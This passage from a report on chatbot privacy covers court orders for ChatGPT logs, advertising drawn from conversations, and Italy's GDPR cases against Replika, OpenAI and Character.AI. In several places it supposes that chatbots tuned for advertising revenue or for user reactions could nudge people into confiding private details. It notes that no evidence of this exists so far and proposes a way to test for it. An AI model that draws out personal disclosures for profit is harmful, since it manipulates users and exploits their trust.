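Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warned that police, employers and courts can also obtain conversations. The best-known court order came in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if users had asked for their deletion. The publishers wanted to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI fought the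 order on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the safeguards were enough. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, and a protective order restricted who could see it. The district judge also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

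Under that reasoning, the act of confiding in a chatbot counts against the user. Patients also speak voluntarily to doctors, but doctors owe them a duty of secrecy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a comparison of five leading chatbots' policies and interfaces, and observed that nothing resembling professional secrecy governs these chatbots.

The publishers' lawyers wanted evidence about articles and had no interest in users' private lives, so the conversations were exposed to a limited group but not exploited. Removing names reduces the harm, but someone could still make the kind of inference that Wang and colleagues tested.

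### Advertising and resale

Companies can also profit from conversations without letting outsiders read them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for hiking boots. The change took effect that December. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target advertising.

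OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the advertising company Criteo was a partner in the pilot, which covered people on the free tier. OpenAI said it would choose advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation, but that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and advertisers would not see the chats. It also said advertisements would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Jazlan and colleagues noted that Microsoft has also introduced advertising in Copilot.

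These limits rule out the most alarming uses, such as selling pills to someone who has just described a panic attack. How well they work depends on how a company classifies a conversation. If someone asks for recipes for one person because their partner has left, software could easily file the conversation under food, even though it also reveals a breakup. An advertiser can also learn something from a click without seeing the chat. If a company shows an advertisement for a moving service only to people discussing a move, anyone who clicks has probably been discussing one.

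Advertising of this kind counts as exploitation even if it exposes no private information. It's a mild form when users know about it, and many may consider it a fair exchange for a free service. But users can only judge that if they understand that the chatbot they're confiding in also helps select the advertisements.

Free browser add-ons such as ad blockers may be copying people's entire conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to a report by Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, summarised by SC Media. Dryburgh reported that the copies end up in a searchable database that companies pay to use. He ran 205 searches on one such platform and retrieved about 490 prompts on sensitive subjects, from at least 435 users. Pseudonyms replaced the users' identities, but the text still contained names, birth dates, medical information and immigration status. If the account is accurate,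 third parties rather than the chatbot companies are exposing and exploiting these conversations.

### How close these cases come to the 2021 warning

There is no evidence in these incidents that a chatbot asked questions to obtain the information that later leaked. The 2023 bug would have revealed a conversation's title whether the user had volunteered the subject or ChatGPT had coaxed it out of them, and a tracking script collects whatever is on the page. Some of the leaked conversations probably contained answers to a chatbot's follow-up questions, but nobody has separated those from the rest.

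Weidinger and colleagues warned about surveillance as well as steering, and the trackers come closest to the surveillance they described. Trackers can collect confided information continuously, across many services, and attach it to a named person. However, the company receiving the information can't influence what the chatbot asks. Google, for example, can't make You.com's chatbot more sympathetic so that users reveal more.

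Advertising by the chatbot's own operator matches the warning better, because the same company controls the questions and earns money from the answers. If personal details made advertisements more profitable, tuning the chatbot for revenue could cause the unintended nudging that Weidinger and colleagues described.

There is no evidence so far that OpenAI or Meta has designed its chatbot to draw out personal information for advertising. Outsiders could test for this by creating matched accounts, some with advertisements and some without, sending them the same messages, and counting the personal questions the chatbot asks in reply. A consistent difference would be the first good sign that advertising had changed what a chatbot asks its users.

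## Italy's actions against Replika and ChatGPT

In early 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI and Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It later fined both companies under the GDPR, but a court has since annulled OpenAI's fine. The Replika case bears more directly on trust because people use the app to talk about their feelings, and because Luka argued that users who confide in it have consented by doing so.

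Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each way it uses personal data. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, the public interest, and the company's own legitimate interests. A chatbot operator may therefore need one basis for answering a user and another for training a model on what the user wrote. Articles 12 and 13 require the company to explain these uses and their legal bases clearly, and to say how long it keeps the data. One of the general principles in Article 5 is data minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose requires.

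Article 9 is stricter about special-category data, such as information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A company may not use this data unless an exception applies, for example if the person explicitly consents.

### The order against Replika

Replika users create a virtual companion and choose whether it is a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka presented Replika as a way to understand one's feelings, track one's mood and calm anxiety. Most of the public detail about the case comes from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that ended the first investigation.

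The Garante began that investigation after press reports and some checks of its own. On 2 February 2023 its president issued an urgent order, no. 39/2023, which temporarily barred Luka from processing the data of people in Italy. The president thought Luka might be breaching Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25, and that Replika posed concrete risks to minors. Replika had no age check, and some of its replies conflicted with the protection owed to children and other vulnerable people.

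Luka blocked Replika in Italy and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 22 June 2023, in decision no. 280, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on every registration page, and add a cooling-off period so that a rejected child couldn't immediately enter a different birth date. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, including the right to have data erased. Finally, it had to send the Garante one plan for keeping out under-18s and another for letting users flag inappropriate replies. In July Luka reported that it had met all six conditions.

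The conditions did not restrict what Replika could ask its users. The rights to object and to erasure gave users some control over what they had already disclosed, but only if they exercised those rights.

### Whether confiding counts as consent

In a letter of 31 March 2023, Luka told the Garante that it did not collect special-category data. It argued that users shared such data spontaneously while talking to Replika, so explicit consent under Article 9 covered the sharing.

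The two parts of this argument are hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't collect sensitive data needs no consent to use it. In May, Luka told the Garante that it had a database of everything users sent through the chat, which would include anything they wrote about their health or sex lives. When Luka said it didn't collect sensitive data, it may have meant that it never requested such data on a form.

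Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and specific to a purpose, and for special-category data it must also be explicit. Someone who tells Replika that they are depressed presumably wants a reply that takes this into account, and it would be strange to make them sign a form first. But wanting a reply doesn't mean agreeing that Luka may keep the message for years or use it to improve a model. If spontaneous disclosure were enough, Article 9's stricter rule would not protect anyone who confides in a chatbot, because the disclosure itself would satisfy it.

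Such disclosures are also unlikely to be spontaneous. An app that offers to track moods and play a therapist invites people to talk about their mental health, even if it never asks directly. Accepting Luka's argument would reward elicitation, because an operator could claim more consent if its chatbot were better at getting people to disclose information.

The Garante did not rule on the argument in its published decision. When it sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024, it cited Articles 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 24 and 25, but no longer Article 9. The 2025 decision mentions Article 9 only when it describes the 2023 order and Luka's letter, and in a list of provisions that put the principle of lawfulness into practice. The published text omits the passages on the fine while Luka's appeal is pending. Those passages might mention sensitive data, but the Garante published its full list of infringements,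 and Article 9 isn't on it. Article 9 is also missing from the articles listed in EDPB's *AI* (2025), a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

The Garante didn't explain why it had dropped Article 9. It may have chosen the charges that were easiest to prove. Reading a privacy policy is enough to see that a legal basis is missing, whereas deciding when a confession amounts to consent would have meant setting a precedent.

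### How Luka used conversations to develop its model

In a letter of 8 May 2023, Luka described how it used conversations to improve Replika. Users could react to a reply with a label such as "like", "love" or "offensive", and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka collected these reactions along with "snippets", short pieces of conversation that showed what the user was reacting to. It then removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and used them to fine-tune the model and build filters against inappropriate output.

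Luka said that it used no personal data to develop its model, because nobody could link the resulting data to an individual. That conclusion doesn't follow, because removing names from someone's conversation is already a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. A snippet about an unusual event could also identify a person without naming them. Still, profiling someone from short, shuffled snippets should be much harder than from the full conversations that Wang and colleagues tested.

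If users tended to "love" replies that asked about their feelings, training on those reactions could also cause the unintended nudging described in the 2021 warning. The Garante's decision contains no evidence on whether this happened.

### The fine on Luka

Luka neither answered the 2024 charges nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025, in decision no. 232, the Garante found that Luka's practices as of 2 February 2023 had broken the GDPR in several ways. It fined the company €5 million and announced the fine the next month in *AI* (2025).

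Luka had breached Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 by failing to identify its legal bases. Its privacy policy stated that it processed data when necessary for the service, with users' consent, or when otherwise authorised by law. Luka didn't connect any of these to a particular use and gave no basis for developing the model. *Key GDPR Fines in Mid-2025* (2025), a blog post, pointed out that many companies' policies contain similar wording. Luka later produced an impact assessment that named a contract as the basis for chatting and legitimate interests as the basis for model development. But the assessment was undated, so it couldn't prove that Luka had chosen those bases before the order.

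Replika's privacy policy also breached the transparency rules in Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 of the GDPR. It was available only in English, did not clearly state how long data would be stored, and did not distinguish between using data for chatting and using it for model development. It did not make clear that Replika was for adults only, and it could mislead users about whether their data went to the United States.

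The remaining infringements, of Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), concerned children. People could sign up with just a name, an email address and a gender, and Replika did not block users who made clear that they were under 18. The Garante treated this partly as a failure of data minimisation, because Replika was meant for adults and Luka had no need for any child's data. The Garante did not uphold the charge about children's consent, because Luka did not officially offer the service to them.

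By April 2025, Luka had corrected the statement of its legal bases, but other faults remained. The privacy policy was still only in English. A child could give a false age when signing up and later enter the real one in their profile without losing access. The cooling-off period didn't work in a browser's incognito mode if the user entered a new email address, even a made-up one. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems.

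The Garante expressly left open whether a contract and legitimate interests were valid bases for what Luka did. It has since opened a separate investigation into the whole life cycle of Replika's AI system. It announced in May 2025 that it had asked Luka what kinds of data the company used in training, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data. The investigation could still address whether Luka may train on confided conversations, including those about health. The Garante's *Press Room*, a selection of its announcements in English, lists no result as of July 2026. The Garante's website still describes Luka's appeal against the fine as pending.

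### The orders and fine against OpenAI

The ChatGPT case began with press reports of a March 2023 fault that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante's president issued urgent order no. 112, temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Beyond the fault, the Garante said that OpenAI was collecting personal data unlawfully and had no system for checking children's ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people and that children might receive unsuitable answers, as its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts.

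OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante agreed in decision no. 114 to suspend the ban if the company took measures including a campaign in the Italian mass media, due by 15 May, to inform people about how ChatGPT used their data. The Garante announced on 28 April that ChatGPT was back in Italy, with more transparency and stronger rights for users and non-users.

The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in decision no. 755. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that later heard OpenAI's appeal, listed the infringements. The Garante had found that OpenAI

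- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach;
- could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started;
- had an inadequate privacy policy;
- had no adequate system for checking users' ages;
- did not carry out the information campaign that decision no. 114 required.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to the Reuters report *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach* in Asharq Al-Awsat.

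### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI gave ten reasons for overturning the decision. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma accepted the first, which was that the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide the case.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that operate across several EU countries. The authority in the country where a company has its only or main European establishment takes the lead and works with the others. If the company has no European establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had none when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the Garante could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already sent OpenAI its charges by then, and it issued its decision almost nine months later.

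The Garante argued that this change made no difference to infringements that OpenAI had already completed. It had sent the Irish authority its files on the infringements it considered ongoing and kept the rest. The court rejected that division, relying mostly on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there unless the first authority has already issued a final decision. The Garante pointed to a passage saying that the issue mainly concerns continuing infringements, but the court observed that "mainly" does not exclude completed ones.

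The judge also objected on practical grounds that, if competence depended on whether an infringement was complete, a court would have to examine the infringement before it could decide which authority should have examined it. Several authorities might then handle parts of the same case. Other European authorities with cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

This reading seems sensible, though its result is awkward. The Garante lawfully opened its case and investigated for more than a year, then lost because OpenAI's legal position in Europe had changed. The court recognised that the question was new and left each side to pay its own costs.

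The court annulled the whole decision, including the order for a new campaign, without considering OpenAI's other nine objections. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models, explained its practices properly or should have reported the breach. Neither the judgment nor the annulled fine establishes whether OpenAI followed the law.

The Garante has since taken decision no. 755 off its website. A notice on the page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the removal as temporary, which leaves room for an appeal, though the notice mentions none. If the judgment stands, any action over the same practices will be up to the Irish authority. According to commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum, there is a growing gap in Europe between the amount of official guidance on AI training and the amount of formal enforcement, of which there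 is almost none. The commentary names Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as a notable exception.

### Luka's claim to a Dutch office

Luka had also tried to move its case to another country. In May 2023 it told the Garante that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands, where some of its staff took part in decisions about data and model development. If that was true, the Dutch authority should have led the case.

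The Garante rejected the claim for lack of evidence. Luka hadn't named the Dutch company or provided any registration document, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. OpenAI, by contrast, had formal recognition from the Irish authority. The Rome judgment therefore doesn't by itself undermine the Replika fine. But if Luka could prove on appeal that it had a genuine Dutch establishment before April 2025, it could make much the same argument as OpenAI.

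In both decisions, the Garante faulted the company for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis in time, so neither decision establishes whether a company may train a model on what people confide to its chatbot.

### The fine on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people, including minors, create and talk to fictional characters. The Garante opened an investigation into its maker, Character Technologies, on 7 November 2024 and fined it €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). The Garante announced the fine six days later. The company had given users inadequate information, had been late to assess the risks to their data and appoint an EU representative, and had weak age checks. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reported that the company must improve those checks, make minors'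 accounts private by default, and report back within 120 days. The provisions it had breached did not include Article 9.

### Whether the cases dealt with elicitation

None of these decisions examined whether a chatbot had led its users to confide private information. The findings on legal basis and transparency concern what companies do with information once they have it, and the charge that OpenAI failed to report a breach concerns the exposure of that information. The rules on children are more relevant, because a child who can't open an account can't confide in the chatbot. But they don't protect lonely adults, although the Garante had expressed concern in 2023 about vulnerable people in general.

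The Garante could establish most of its findings against Luka by reading the privacy policy and testing the sign-up page. To find out whether Replika elicits private information by steering people towards intimate subjects, it would have had to examine transcripts, the instructions Luka gives the model, and the measures Luka uses to tune the model. In April 2023 the Garante asked Luka what data it collected, how it collected them and whether it used them for training. The Garante's summary of that request includes no question about how Replika was designed to lead a conversation.

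The Garante used the principle of data minimisation to object to Luka's holding children's data. A regulator could also apply it to a chatbot's questions, by asking whether the operator needs the answers. A recipe assistant that asked about users' moods might fail that test. The test would be harder to apply to more intimate services, because their operators can claim to need more private information. Luka, for example, could argue that Replika, as an app for emotional support, needs to know almost anything about how its users feel.
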